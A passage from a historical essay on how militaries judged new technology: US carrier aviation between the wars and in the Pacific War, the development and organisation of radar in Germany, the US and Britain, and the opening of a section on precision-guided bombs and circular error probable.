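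In November 1920 the navy set off explosive charges on the old battleship *Indiana* to measure the damage bombs would do, and had aircraft drop dummy bombs to see how many would hit. Mitchell said the navy had rigged the tests to make bombs look weak. Horwood and Price disagree, and their case is stronger. The charges were heavier than any bomb a carrier's aircraft could carry, which if anything favoured the aircraft, and the number of hits impressed the navy.

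Mitchell got a new public test in June and July 1921, when army and navy aircraft bombed captured German warships at sea. His aircraft sank the battleship *Ostfriesland* with 2,000-pound bombs. The seven bombs that did the damage burst in the water beside the ship and broke open its hull. Mitchell kept bombing past the agreed stopping point, so the navy's engineers could not inspect the damage.

The trial proved what the navy already believed, that a big enough bomb could sink a battleship. It was weaker evidence about war at sea, because the *Ostfriesland* lay at anchor with no crew to fire back and the bombers had flown from land. The Joint Board, a committee of senior army and navy officers, noted that as far as it knew, no plane had ever taken off from a carrier with a bomb that could seriously damage a major ship. It expected that to change and already considered carriers essential to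 an efficient fleet.

Some of the boldest claims for the carrier came from inside the navy. Rear Admiral William Sims, president of the Naval War College, told a congressional committee in February 1921 that the carrier might become "a capital ship more powerful than the battleship". (Capital ships are a fleet's main fighting ships.) Sims thought torpedo planes attacking from two sides at once would be impossible to stop. But he also said that torpedoes tended to break when they hit the water and that the navy still lacked the right planes. He called his view a bet on American engineers and said he would rather spend money on carriers and aircraft straight away.

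The General Board, the admirals who advised on what ships to build, was unwilling to risk so much. In the early 1920s the board called it "the height of unwisdom" for a naval power to change its practice on "mere theories as to the future development of new and untried weapons". Sims and the board largely agreed about what aircraft could do at the time but disagreed about how much to spend based on a forecast.

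Sims was right about where carriers were heading, but he would have converted the wrong ships. He wanted to use six unfinished battleships instead of the faster battle cruisers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of the major navies, let the United States turn two unfinished battle cruisers into carriers instead of scrapping them. The navy learned more from these two ships, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, than from any paper study.

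Mitchell is an awkward example for people who tell this story as a warning against doubt, because the single air force he campaigned for would probably have taken carrier aviation out of the navy's control just as the navy was learning to use it. A court martial convicted him in 1925 for publicly attacking his superiors, and Congress let each service keep its own aircraft. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, calls the failure of Mitchell's campaign fortunate, but also credits him with pressing the navy to get aircraft to sea by the mid-1920s.

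### What carrier aircraft could not yet do

Van Tol finds two main technical reasons why few admirals accepted the carrier as an independent striking force. Bombs small enough for a carrier plane to lift would not sink a large warship. Torpedoes could, but dropping one meant flying low and slowly into the ship's gunfire, which van Tol describes as almost suicidal. Carriers were also easy to disable, and in the 1920s one carrier could keep only a handful of aircraft in the air.

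| Limit in the mid-1920s | What removed it | When it gave way |
|---|---|---|
| About six aircraft in the air per carrier | Faster work on the flight deck | 1926–29 |
| Bombs too light to sink major warships | Stronger engines and purpose-built dive-bombers | By 1942 against carriers |
| Torpedo attack close to suicidal | Surprise, then better aircraft and fighter cover | 1940–41 against ships in harbour; 1944 against battleships at sea |
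| Little warning of an enemy air attack | Shipboard radar | From 1941, and dependably by 1944 |

The dates are approximate and depend on the target as well as the weapon. British torpedo planes from the carrier *Illustrious* disabled three Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto in November 1940, and Japanese planes did far more damage at Pearl Harbor in December 1941. But at Midway, six months later, American torpedo squadrons attacked without fighter protection, and the Japanese shot down nearly all of their planes. An American officer who called torpedo attack suicidal would still have been right in June 1942, at least about American torpedo planes.

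A light bomb was enough to tear up a carrier's wooden flight deck, and a carrier that can't launch or land planes is useless until its crew repairs the deck. The navy discovered through war games that aircraft were therefore a serious threat to other carriers well before they were a serious threat to battleships.

### From the game floor to the flight deck

At the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, officers moved model ships across a floor under rules that the staff based on the speed, armour and guns of the real ships. Sims had told Congress that he would give half of a class a fleet with carriers and the other half a fleet of battleships, and have them fight each other.

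In a war game in January 1925, an American fleet with two large carriers met a British fleet with six small ones. The two sides had about the same number of aircraft. After 87 moves, bombs had wrecked both American flight decks but sunk no carriers, and all six British carriers still worked. British aircraft could now correct their battleships' aim at ranges beyond the gunners' sight by watching where the shells fell. The Americans could not, which helped to decide the battle between the big guns.

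The staff also concluded that the navy should build several small carriers, which turned out to be poor advice. According to van Tol, a navy board recommended five in 1927, all to the *Ranger* design, which proved unsatisfactory. The navy was lucky to build only one. The games were good at showing how the parts of a battle affected one another, but less good at showing what it would be like to operate a small carrier in heavy seas.

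Over many games the players found that a carrier attacks in pulses. After launching its aircraft, it can do little until it has landed, refuelled and rearmed them. The side that struck first therefore had a great advantage, and the best measure of a carrier's power was the number of aircraft it could put in the air together.

Captain Joseph Reeves, an expert on battleship gunnery, had run the tactics department at Newport. In October 1925 he took charge of the battle fleet's aircraft, and was surprised to learn that the navy's experimental carrier, the *Langley*, had never had more than six planes in the air at once. In *Midway*, Wildenberg (2005) traces the problem to a landing routine the Americans had copied from the British. The crew took each plane down to the hangar by lift before the next could land. This kept the deck clear, so a pilot who missed the wires that stop a landing plane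 could take off and try again.

Reeves had the crew push each plane to the front of the deck and leave it there. A *crash barrier*, a fence of cables across the deck, protected the parked planes from any pilot who missed the wires. Each member of the deck crew had a single job and wore a colour that identified it, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2025). Men in green unhooked planes from the wires, men in blue moved them, and men in purple refuelled them.

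An earlier article on the same blog, Naval Gazing's *Carrier Design and Organizational Structure* (2024), gives about five minutes per landing for the British routine in the mid-1920s and about 30 seconds for the American one. To land 40 aircraft would take:

- 40 × 5 minutes = 200 minutes by the British routine;
- 40 × 30 seconds = 20 minutes by the American routine.

If 40 planes return with enough fuel for another 20 minutes, a carrier using the American routine can land them all. A carrier using the British routine can land only five before the rest run out of fuel and come down in the sea, so there is no point in launching 40. Parking planes on deck also let a carrier hold more than would fit in its hangar.

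By February 1926 the *Langley* could keep 16 planes in the air, and a year later 22. In April 1928 it sailed for Hawaii with 42 on board. These increases came without a larger ship or a new weapon. An officer who concluded from the *Langley* in 1925 that carriers could never launch a large attack would have mistaken the way the ship was operated for a technical limit, and waiting for better aircraft would not have revealed the mistake.

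The new routine was dangerous and the *Langley*'s pilots protested, but Reeves could overrule them. William Moffett, who ran the Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until he died in 1933, accepted a high rate of aircraft damage in peacetime in order to find out what worked. He also protected officers like Reeves from interference, and he held his post long enough to see experiments through.

### What the umpires ruled

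The navy tested ideas from Newport in *fleet problems*, its annual exercises at sea. In Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929, Reeves took the *Saratoga* away from the attacking fleet and ran fast towards the Panama Canal. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* describes a launch before dawn on 26 January, about 140 miles from the canal's southern entrance. The planes took the defenders completely by surprise, and the umpires ruled that they had destroyed two locks. The strike had 70 planes according to that account and 83 according to Wildenberg, but by either count no carrier had launched so many before.

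The umpires also ruled that the defenders had sunk the *Saratoga* twice, according to the U.S. Navy's own account. Airmen could still say that one ship had closed the canal, but battleship officers could answer that doing so would have meant losing one of the only two such ships the United States had.

In the other famous exercise, off Hawaii, Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell launched 152 planes from the *Saratoga* and the *Lexington* in rough seas before dawn on Sunday 7 February 1932 and surprised Pearl Harbor, as American Heritage's *Early Warning* recounts. The air commander's report from that month, the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932), indicates that the raid was part of an exercise with the army. Histories often place it instead in Fleet Problem XIII, which followed shortly afterwards, as Jones (2026) does in *Strategic Adaptation Under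 Fire*.

War Room (2026) reports that the umpires judging Yarnell's raid imposed heavy losses on the attackers and played down the damage ashore. No country had ever fought such a battle, so they had to guess. When Japan later sent about 350 planes against the same harbour, it lost 29 of them, or roughly 8 percent. This suggests that the umpires expected too much of gunners who had been taken by surprise, but it doesn't prove that they were wrong about 1932, because Japan's planes were much better than Yarnell's biplanes and came from six carriers instead of two.

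In Fleet Problem XIII that March, and in most of the exercises around it, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* fought on opposite sides. The carrier that struck first repeatedly won. Wildenberg finds that by the mid-1930s American officers understood that their carriers' first task was to find and wreck the enemy's flight decks. The navy then developed planes that could both scout and dive-bomb. This work led to the Douglas Dauntless, whose crews sank the Japanese carriers at Midway.

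The admirals took the results seriously but changed little in response. Jones finds that official reports on the exercises focused on what had gone wrong and interpreted the other results on the assumption that battleships would decide the war. Battleship admirals wanted carriers to stay near the battle line for mutual protection. Airmen replied that speed was a carrier's best protection and that staying with slow battleships would get it sunk. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King, himself a qualified pilot, warned against using carriers for sustained attacks because they were so vulnerable while launching and landing planes.

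Much of this caution was reasonable. Carriers were vulnerable, and the treaty limited their number. Aircraft also improved so fast in the 1930s that any plane the navy bought was soon obsolete. If the navy had rebuilt itself around carriers in 1929, it would have been left with outdated biplanes. The General Board advised against building up large stocks of carrier aircraft in 1937 for the same reason.

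The lack of thought about using carriers in groups is harder to excuse. The navy had too few carriers for a proper trial at sea, but players in the war games at Newport could have had as many model carriers as they liked. Van Tol found no record that they tried grouping carriers in the 1930s, and calls this puzzling, since Reeves commanded the whole fleet in the middle of the decade. Chester Nimitz, who led the Pacific Fleet from the end of 1941, later said that the games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the suicide planes. His claim is hard to reconcile with what happened to American carriers in 1942.

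### How Britain lost its lead

In 1918 Britain was far ahead in carrier aviation. It had the only carrier with a full-length flight deck, and Admiral David Beatty planned to send torpedo planes from carriers against the German fleet in harbour, according to Invention & Technology's *How They Got Planes On Ship*. The war ended before anyone could try it. British carrier crews carried out that kind of attack at Taranto 22 years later.

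By then the Royal Navy had fallen behind the American and Japanese navies. When the RAF took over all British military aircraft in 1918, it also took the naval officers who knew most about aircraft. The RAF promoted believers in strategic bombing. The navy had to ask a rival service for every aircraft, and the RAF opposed larger carriers because they would have needed more planes. The pilots on board belonged to a separate service and the captain usually knew little about flying, so no British captain could have pushed his pilots as Reeves pushed the crew of the *Langley*.

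These arrangements produced evidence that supported the doubts about carriers. British carriers had small air groups and landed them slowly, so in exercises they could find an enemy fleet and correct the battleships' aim but could not do much damage themselves. The navy based its plans on those results, so it had little reason to ask for more aircraft. Van Tol says the Royal Navy was learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships. British officers could have been honest about what they saw and still have underestimated the carrier, because they had never seen one operate at full strength.

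Will Edwards calculates in the *International Journal of Naval History* that by 1941 the US Navy had 537 tons of carrier for each attack aircraft and the Royal Navy had 1,430. At those rates, a 27,000-ton carrier would hold about 50 American attack aircraft or 19 British ones. Edwards attributes the difference to aircraft and engines that the Bureau of Aeronautics had developed especially for carriers. The American practice of parking aircraft on deck and the heavy armour on Britain's newest carriers must also explain much of the gap.

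RAF control wasn't the only thing that held Britain back. Britain had built most of its carriers before anyone knew what a carrier needed, and it could not afford to replace them. Being first was therefore a disadvantage, which supports the General Board's warning against committing too early. British naval officers were also capable innovators. They worked out how to direct fighters by radar before the Americans did. After the war, when the Royal Navy controlled its own aircraft again, they introduced the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the mirror landing aid. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) shows that the US Navy adopted all three.

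Japan had no separate air force, and its navy kept its own airmen. It lost several years to a poor design, probably borrowed from Britain, that stacked short flight decks above one another. But in April 1941 it put all its large carriers under a single command, which the United States did not do until well into the war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack, still expected a final battle between battleships. At Midway he kept his three most powerful battleships far behind the carriers, waiting for that battle. The Japanese navy had organised its carriers to fight together but had not concluded that they were now its main force, whereas Britain had believed in the tank but organised its tank forces badly.

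### From Santa Cruz to Task Force 58

After the attack on Pearl Harbor, carriers became the US Navy's main striking force because so many of its battleships were sunk or damaged. The carrier crews had trained well for fights between single carriers. At Midway they sank four Japanese carriers and lost one, helped by broken Japanese codes and a good deal of luck. Squadrons from different ships arrived separately, but the dive-bombers happened to attack at the right moment.

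The Battle of the Santa Cruz Islands, in October 1942, went much worse. American carriers still operated singly or in loose pairs, with no common way of arranging their escorts, timing their launches or directing their fighters. The Japanese sank the *Hornet* and badly damaged the *Enterprise*. The United States had now lost four of the seven carriers it had before Pearl Harbor. The captain of the *Enterprise*, Osborne Hardison, reported that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine".

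Jones traces how the navy developed a shared carrier doctrine. Rear Admiral Frederick Sherman drafted rules for keeping several carriers in one tight formation and coordinating their launches. King's staff did not circulate its two secret bulletins on the previous autumn's failures until March 1943. In mid-1943 the Pacific Fleet issued a new manual, PAC-10, which taught every ship the same procedures. Until then each commander had trained his group in his own methods, and ships that joined in a hurry did not know them. Under PAC-10, a carrier or destroyer could move to a different group and fight effectively straight away.

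By early 1944 Vice Admiral Marc Mitscher's Task Force 58 was attacking Japanese bases with several groups of carriers at once. Fighters went in at dawn to clear the sky, and bombers followed in relays. The players at Newport had found that a single carrier attacks in pulses, but with a dozen carriers, some could launch planes while others landed them, so the attack could continue without a break. Before the war, it made sense to spread carriers out because an enemy who found one would then miss the rest. Radar and the combat information centers that handled its reports made it safer to keep them together, where they could share fighters and guns.

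Jones gives most of the credit to learning, and argues that Japan learned more slowly, although it began the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots. The United States also built far more carriers than Japan, completing 17 new large carriers, eight light ones and 77 small escort carriers by the end of the war. The effects of learning and shipbuilding are hard to separate, because the navy couldn't practise with a dozen carriers until it had that many. But many of the key ideas date from late 1942 and early 1943, before most of the new ships arrived.

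Wildenberg and van Tol imply different dates for when doubts about the carrier stopped being sound. Wildenberg regards Midway, in June 1942, as the final phase of the revolution in carrier warfare. Van Tol holds that the navy did not put the mature idea of carriers as an independent striking force into practice until 1944. An officer who said in late 1942 that the navy did not yet know how to use carriers together would have been right, even though carriers had already won a major battle at Midway.

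### Whether carriers replaced battleships

A December 1942 article for the U.S. Naval Institute called the carrier "an untried weapon no longer" and said the battleship's role in winning sea battles had practically vanished. But a month earlier, the American battleship *Washington* had sunk the Japanese battleship *Kirishima* by gunfire off Guadalcanal at night, when carrier aircraft of the time could do very little.

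Historians have since challenged the idea that carriers simply replaced battleships. Thomas Hone (2013), in *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II*, calls it a myth that the navy's existing doctrine let it substitute carriers directly for the battleships it had lost. Trent Hone (2009), in *U.S. Navy Surface Battle Doctrine and Victory in the Pacific*, finds more continuity, but in tactical principles. Battleship officers had spent the 1930s learning to concentrate their strength and to attack with every type of ship and aircraft together, and the carrier task forces kept those principles. The task forces also included new battleships that were fast enough to keep up and could protect the carriers from enemy warships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Battleship Paid Dividends* (1946), each had about twenty medium guns, mainly for use against aircraft,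 and some 125 lighter anti-aircraft barrels.

James FitzSimonds goes further in an article reviewed in The Diplomat's *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater* (2020), arguing that battleships remained central to naval power throughout the war. He says carrier aircraft alone sank very few of them, and only in 1944 and 1945, when the Americans had overwhelming numbers. If he is right, the doubt about whether carrier planes could sink a battleship at sea remained sound for two years after Midway, and admirals on both sides kept their battleships too far from the fighting.

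The reviewer accepts part of this but thinks it goes too far. Aircraft that could not sink a battleship could still damage it and leave it for submarines or other ships to finish. Battleships had almost no chance of sinking a carrier, because their heaviest guns reached about 20 miles and carriers could launch aircraft from much farther away. Reeves launched his planes 140 miles from the Panama Canal in 1929, and the Japanese struck Pearl Harbor from more than 200 miles away.

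In the navy's battle plans of the 1930s, carriers provided air cover for the battleships, but by 1944 the fast battleships were escorting the carriers. The United States had 25 battleships at the end of the war and only four by the early 1960s.

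## Radar: ignored in some places, built into a system in others

Radar made it safer for American carriers to fight close together, but the US Navy had been slow to fund it. Two of its engineers detected a ship by radio in 1922, but the navy did not test a radar set at sea until 1937. The German navy had turned down a radio ship detector in 1904. In these cases, radar seems to be another good invention that officers dismissed.

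Britain, by contrast, took radar seriously from the start. Its Air Ministry offered money within weeks of hearing the idea, and by the summer of 1939 the country had a working air defence network built around radar. Germany and the United States also had good sets by then. Their worst failures came later, when a radar operator detected the enemy approaching but the warning did no good.

### How an echo gives a position

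A radar transmitter sends out a very short burst of radio waves, called a pulse, and metal objects reflect a little of it back. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the delay before the echo arrives gives the distance:

- distance = speed × delay ÷ 2, because the pulse has to go out and come back;
- for a delay of a thousandth of a second, 300,000 × 0.001 ÷ 2 = 150 kilometres.

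Finding the direction is harder. With a narrow beam, operators can find it by turning the aerial until the echo is strongest. Chain Home, Britain's first radar network, used waves more than ten metres long, which need an enormous aerial to form a narrow beam. Its transmitters instead sent pulses across a wide stretch of sky, and operators compared the strength of the echo in aerials facing different ways. The system measured distance well but direction rather poorly. An error of five degrees at 100 kilometres puts an aircraft almost 9 kilometres from its true position.

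The earliest radio detectors sent out continuous waves instead of pulses, so there was no starting point for timing an echo. They could detect an object but not measure its distance.

### Hülsmeyer's ship detector

Christian Hülsmeyer, a 22-year-old German inventor, wanted to prevent collisions in fog. His "telemobiloscope" made radio waves with an electric spark and detected their reflection with a glass tube of metal filings. The reflected waves made the filings cling together and let a current flow, which rang a bell.

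In *Hülsmeyer's early radar commitments*, Bauer (2004) reconstructed the trials of Hülsmeyer's device from newspapers and company archives. In a hotel courtyard in Cologne in May 1904, the device detected a metal gate ten metres away through a curtain. In June, on a small steamer in Rotterdam harbour, it responded whenever a ship passed. The shipping companies recorded in their minutes that the principle was correct. But a second trial, at the Hook of Holland, failed, and in the next year's minutes the companies predicted that "probably nothing more will be heard of it".

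The German navy wasn't interested either. *98 Years of the RADAR Principle* (Ender, 2002) reports that the navy's experts said a ship's steam whistle carried farther than the device could detect. Ender, a radar engineer, said he was no historian, and he cites no document for this. If the experts did say it, their objection was reasonable for avoiding collisions but weaker for war, because an enemy warship would not sound its whistle. The device's range was short. ETHW's *Milestones:Radar Predecessor, 1904* puts it at several hundred metres in Cologne, and Ender gives a maximum of 3 kilometres.

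Hülsmeyer could not have done much better with the parts available in 1904. There were no amplifiers. His device also had no tuning, so any nearby wireless station could set it off. Bauer suspects interference with coastal stations spoiled the trial at the Hook of Holland. The engineer Jean-Marie Colin doubts the set detected echoes at all, because the receiver was so close to the transmitter that it could have picked up the waves directly. The Rotterdam minutes are evidence against Colin's view, but they describe a short trial with an unfinished machine.

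According to NavWeaps' *German Naval Radar*, the navy refused a similar idea in February 1916, when it told Richard Scherl and the science-fiction writer Hans Dominik that their experimental detector was of no importance to the war effort. Its doubts were sound for about thirty years, because engineers had not yet made such equipment reliable. The navy took up the technology when the physicist Rudolf Kühnhold demonstrated a much better set in October 1934.

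### What the US Navy passed up

In September 1922 Albert Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young were testing high-frequency radio in Washington, with a transmitter on one side of the Potomac and a receiver on the other. The signal faded in and out as a wooden steamer, the *Dorchester*, approached. Within days Taylor wrote to the navy's Bureau of Engineering, suggesting that destroyers some miles apart could detect any ship that passed between them in fog or darkness. He added that he could not yet say whether the idea was practical.

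According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, navy leaders dismissed the discovery as "a wild dream with practically no chance of real success". The article quotes a 1998 biography of William Parsons, an officer who later championed radar. But David Allison, who wrote a detailed history of radar at the Naval Research Laboratory, found that the bureau never answered Taylor's letter and left no record of discussing it. The "wild dream" remark is therefore weak evidence of what anyone thought in 1922.

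Stanford Hooper, who ran the bureau's radio division, later explained that no existing valve could generate short enough waves for a set that would fit a ship or an aircraft, and that more urgent projects needed the money. Hooper had an interest in defending the decision, but the limits of the proposed system support his account. It needed a ship on each side of the target and could not measure the target's distance. Taylor and Young did not press the matter. Allison suggests that a crude early set might have put the navy off better ones, though nobody can test that.

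The bureau's response to the next discovery is harder to defend. In June 1930 Lawrence Hyland, another of the navy's radio engineers, noticed that his meter jumped whenever an aircraft flew over. Taylor sent the bureau an 11-page report. In January 1931 the bureau authorised an investigation but hired nobody, and no one at the laboratory worked on it full time. By July 1932 the laboratory's engineers had detected some aircraft nearly 50 miles from the transmitter. A year later the laboratory had furloughed the engineer in charge. The Depression was partly to blame, since the laboratory's recorded funding fell by a third, from about $691,000 in the 1933 financial year to $459,000 in 1934.

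Edgar Oberlin, the laboratory's director, complained to the secretary of the navy in November 1931 that the bureau thought of radio mainly as a means of communication and spent its money on its own immediate needs. A device for finding aircraft would have helped the whole fleet, but not the bureau that had to pay for it. The navy later moved Oberlin to a largely symbolic post.

The bureau also had a reasonable technical objection. Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar* recounts that in early 1934 the laboratory's equipment could detect aircraft dozens of miles away but could not locate them precisely. The transmitter and receiver had to be too far apart to fit on a ship.

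Pulses removed both shortcomings. According to Patriots Point's *Naval Research Laboratory and Radar*, Robert Page used them to track an aircraft up to a mile away in December 1934. Four years later the battleship *New York* was detecting aircraft at 50 nautical miles. It isn't certain that more money in 1931 would have brought this forward, because the laboratory had already used pulses in the mid-1920s to measure the height of the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer that reflects radio waves. Young admitted that nobody there had thought of using much shorter pulses to find ships and planes.

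### Britain's quick decision

Many British officials believed that no defence could stop bombers, and the RAF's own exercises in 1934 supported that belief. Even when fighter controllers knew in advance where the bombers would be, 70 percent of the bomber crews reached London without seeing a fighter.

The Air Ministry set up a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard, which first met in January 1935. One question was whether radio waves could stop an aircraft's engine or kill its pilot, as newspapers claimed. Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio expert, passed the question to his assistant Arnold Wilkins, who calculated that such a "death ray" would need far more power than anyone could generate. Wilkins suggested using reflected radio waves to detect aircraft instead.

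Hugh Dowding, then in charge of RAF research, liked the proposal but wanted to see it work. Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration* describes a £10,000 grant that depended on a successful trial. On 26 February 1935 a Heyford bomber flew near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry, and a receiver in a field clearly detected it. The trial did not measure the bomber's distance, so it proved little more than Hyland had found in 1930. The American bureau had responded to Hyland's finding by adding a task to a busy laboratory's list, whereas Dowding released the money immediately. By the end of the year Watson-Watt's team could use pulses to detect aircraft about 60 miles away. According to Penley's *Early Radar History*, the government authorised five stations, and the one at Bawdsey, on the Suffolk coast, was operating by August 1936.

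The early sets did not always work. IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015) calls the first attempt to demonstrate radar for air defence, in 1936, "almost disastrous". Once, Dowding was watching the display for approaching aircraft when he heard them pass overhead. A sceptic could reasonably have cited that as proof that radar was not ready. But by April 1937 the Bawdsey station was giving good results, including heights accurate to about 2,000 feet.

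The RAF had meanwhile begun to practise for radar before it had any. In the summer of 1936 Tizard arranged for fighters at Biggin Hill, south of London, to try to intercept other aircraft on the assumption that radar would give 15 minutes' warning. Controllers first worked out the fighters' course with trigonometry and mechanical calculators, which took too long. The station commander, Eustace Grenfell, lost patience and directed a perfect interception by eye.

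Tizard then supplied a simple rule. The controller imagined a line from the fighters to the bombers, measured the angle between that line and the bombers' course, and sent the fighters off at the same angle from their end of the line. If both groups flew at the same speed, they would meet at the top of a triangle with two equal sides. By the end of 1936, more than 90 percent of interceptions succeeded when the bombers kept to a known height, and about 60 percent when they changed it. Using only a few aircraft and an imaginary radar network, the RAF had learned that it needed better information about height.

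### From echo to fighter

By 1940 a report passed through the system in five steps:

1. A Chain Home operator measured the distance and direction of an echo, estimated the height and number of aircraft, and telephoned the figures to Fighter Command's headquarters at Bentley Priory, near London.
2. In the *filter room* there, plotters put the reports on a large map. Several stations often gave different positions for the same aircraft, so staff decided which reports belonged together and gave each formation a single track number.
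3. Headquarters passed each track to the regional group it concerned, whose commander chose which squadrons to send.
4. A controller at a sector station, usually a former pilot, told the squadrons by radio what course and height to fly.
5. The pilots found the enemy by eye and attacked.

Chain Home's aerials faced out to sea, so Observer Corps volunteers tracked raiders by eye and ear once they crossed the coast. Ground stations located British fighters from their radio signals. Coloured markers, matched to five-minute segments on a clock, showed how old each report was.

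Watson-Watt saw this work as part of the invention. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* recounts that he set up a group at Bawdsey in 1937 to develop the filter room with the RAF. The team tried sending results to headquarters by machine, but this was so unreliable that they used the telephone instead. They could also build on the system of observers, telephones and a map table that Edward Ashmore had used to defend London in the First World War. By the 1930s, bombers flew too fast for that system alone. Without radar, defenders had to rely on the human ear and on concrete mirrors that collected sound, which often detected aircraft only 5 miles away. Defence against modern bombers needed both radar and an organisation that could act on its reports.

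| Conditions | Interceptions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Fighters searching without the system, including in France in 1940 | 30% typical, 50% excellent |
| Fighter Command's early operations with the system | About 75% |
| End of the Battle of Britain | Often over 90% |

At these rates, 100 fighter sorties would find the enemy 30 to 50 times without the system and about 90 times with it. For finding the enemy, the system was worth roughly as much as doubling or tripling the number of fighters. The figures go back to a 1941 account by the British government, which had good reason to praise its own defences. Good summer weather also helped the observers. But the historian David Zimmerman's account of the peacetime trials also gives rates above 90 percent, so the wartime figures are at least plausible.

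The system had serious weaknesses. A scientific report in January 1940 described "appallingly low standards" in the filter room, which sometimes received more reports than it could handle. Dowding resisted moving filtering out to the groups until his superiors forced him to in October. The system also depended on pilots seeing their targets. Bournemouth University's *The Magnetron* notes that Tizard worried in 1936 that Chain Home would not be accurate enough at night or in bad weather, and he was right. When Germany turned to night bombing, Fighter Command could do little to stop it until it had fighters with their own radar. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* dates their first success to 19 November 1940, more than two months after the heavy night raids on London had begun.

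### Good sets, poor connections

Germany had some of the best radar in the world. Its navy's Seetakt, introduced in 1936, could measure the distance to a ship to within about 50 metres, and the Freya was an excellent early-warning set. But according to NavWeaps' *Initial Development*, the armed services developed radar separately and, out of secrecy and some jealousy, told one another little. Many air force pilots, and their commander Hermann Göring, also disliked relying on radar.

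On 18 December 1939, a German air force Freya radar detected British bombers near Heligoland an hour from their target. Its operators had no direct way to alert the fighters. Germany sent up around a hundred aircraft, and fewer than half found the bombers. The fighters that found them shot down 12 of the 22, so the Germans won easily and had little reason to fix the problem. Germany had also built its air force mainly to attack, while Britain expected to be bombed.

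German officers then underrated Britain's control system. An intelligence report of July 1940 left it out, and another in August mentioned it only as a weakness, on the grounds that it would tie British fighters to their own sectors and make them less able to meet large raids. The officers knew that Britain had radar, but did not realise how quickly its reports reached the pilots. Germany built a comparable system later in the war, when it had to defend its own cities.

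The most famous failure to act on a radar warning was the American one at Pearl Harbor. On 7 December 1941, two soldiers at the Opana radar station in Hawaii detected a large formation of aircraft about an hour before the attack. They telephoned the army's information centre, where most of the staff had just gone off duty. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who was still there, had almost no training in the job. He knew that a flight of American B-17 bombers was due, assumed the radar had detected them, and told the soldiers not to worry.

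The army had already adopted radar. ASME's *Pearl Harbor's Infamous Technologies* counts five mobile sets around the area, which commanders considered adequate. But telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones required the army and navy to work together, and fighter pilots more than five miles offshore could not reliably talk to the ground. Tyler had no map showing where the B-17s were. At Bentley Priory, staff would have checked the report against other stations and known flights. With an hour's warning, crews at Pearl Harbor could have manned their guns and some fighters could have taken off, though some ships would still have been lost.

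### The combat information center

The US Navy soon had a similar problem at sea. On the night of 8 August 1942, 14 of the 23 Allied warships guarding the landings near Guadalcanal had radar for finding ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. A Japanese squadron without radar surprised the Allied force off Savo Island, sank four cruisers and killed more than 1,000 sailors.

Captains in such night battles received radar readings, lookouts' reports and radio messages separately, and had to combine them in their heads while steering the ship and directing its guns. In another night battle that November, Joseph Wylie, second-in-command of the destroyer *Fletcher*, stayed beside the radar and told the captain and gunners over a headset what it showed, and the ship came through undamaged.

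Later that month Nimitz ordered the ships of the Pacific Fleet to set up what the navy came to call a *combat information center*, a compartment where sailors plotted every report on one picture. An officer interpreted the picture and passed the captain, the gunners and the fighter controllers only what each needed. The center did for one ship roughly what the filter room and control rooms did for Britain. Wylie helped write the handbook for destroyers.

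In August 1943, six American destroyers used radar to surprise four Japanese destroyers at Vela Gulf and sank three without losing a ship. The Americans also had better tactics and more practice by then, so their combat information centers only partly explain the victory. But the navy had had the radar for a year before it won a battle like that.

### What the doubts were about

The best-known scientific quarrel over British radar was about priorities. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and friend of Winston Churchill, joined Tizard's committee in 1935. He wanted more effort put into detecting the heat of aircraft engines and into small bombs hung from parachutes in the bombers' path. The arguments became so bitter that two members, Patrick Blackett and A. V. Hill, resigned in 1936, and the Air Ministry re-formed the committee without Lindemann.

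The novelist C. P. Snow made the quarrel famous in lectures in 1960, which suggested that Lindemann would have held radar back if he had won. Later historians have judged Lindemann less harshly. He believed in radar and complained that the committee was moving too slowly, but he wanted to pursue other methods alongside it. Tizard's priorities were better, because cloud blocks heat radiation and the parachute bombs achieved little. Still, Lindemann hoped that heat detectors would help fighters at night, when Chain Home proved weakest.

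Doubts about the physics were mostly sound and ended fairly quickly. Hülsmeyer's device had no amplifier, the 1922 experiment could not give a distance, and the death ray was impossible. After 1930 the American bureau's doubts were more about who should pay. Britain settled that question faster partly because Dowding controlled the research money and, from 1936, was responsible for air defence, so he had to rely on the results of his own decisions.

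Doubt about radar itself played very little part in the organisational failures of 1941 and 1942. Tyler believed the Opana station had detected a large group of aircraft, and was wrong only about whose they were.

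## Precision munitions: early failures, then a change in bombing

Guided bombs took far longer than radar to prove their value. Germany first used them in 1943, but more than nine out of ten American munitions in the Gulf War of 1991 were still unguided. For much of that time, advocates promised that one bomb would soon be enough for one target, and skeptics had good evidence for their doubts. It is hard to say when the skeptics should have changed their minds.

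### How many bombs a target takes

Air forces measure accuracy by *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius around the aiming point within which half the bombs fall. The chance that one bomb lands within a distance R of the aiming point is:

hit chance = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Suppose a bomb has to land within 10 metres of a bunker to destroy it, and a planner wants a 90 percent chance that at least one bomb does.

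- With a CEP of 100 metres, (10/100)² = 0.01, and each bomb has a hit chance of 1 − 0.5^0.01, or about 0.7 percent. It takes 333 bombs before the chance that they all miss falls below 10 percent.
- With a CEP of 5 metres, (10/5)² = 4, and each bomb has a hit chance of 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94 percent. One bomb is enough.

The number of bombs needed to hit a target grows with the square of the CEP, so a crew that halves its typical error needs about a quarter as many.

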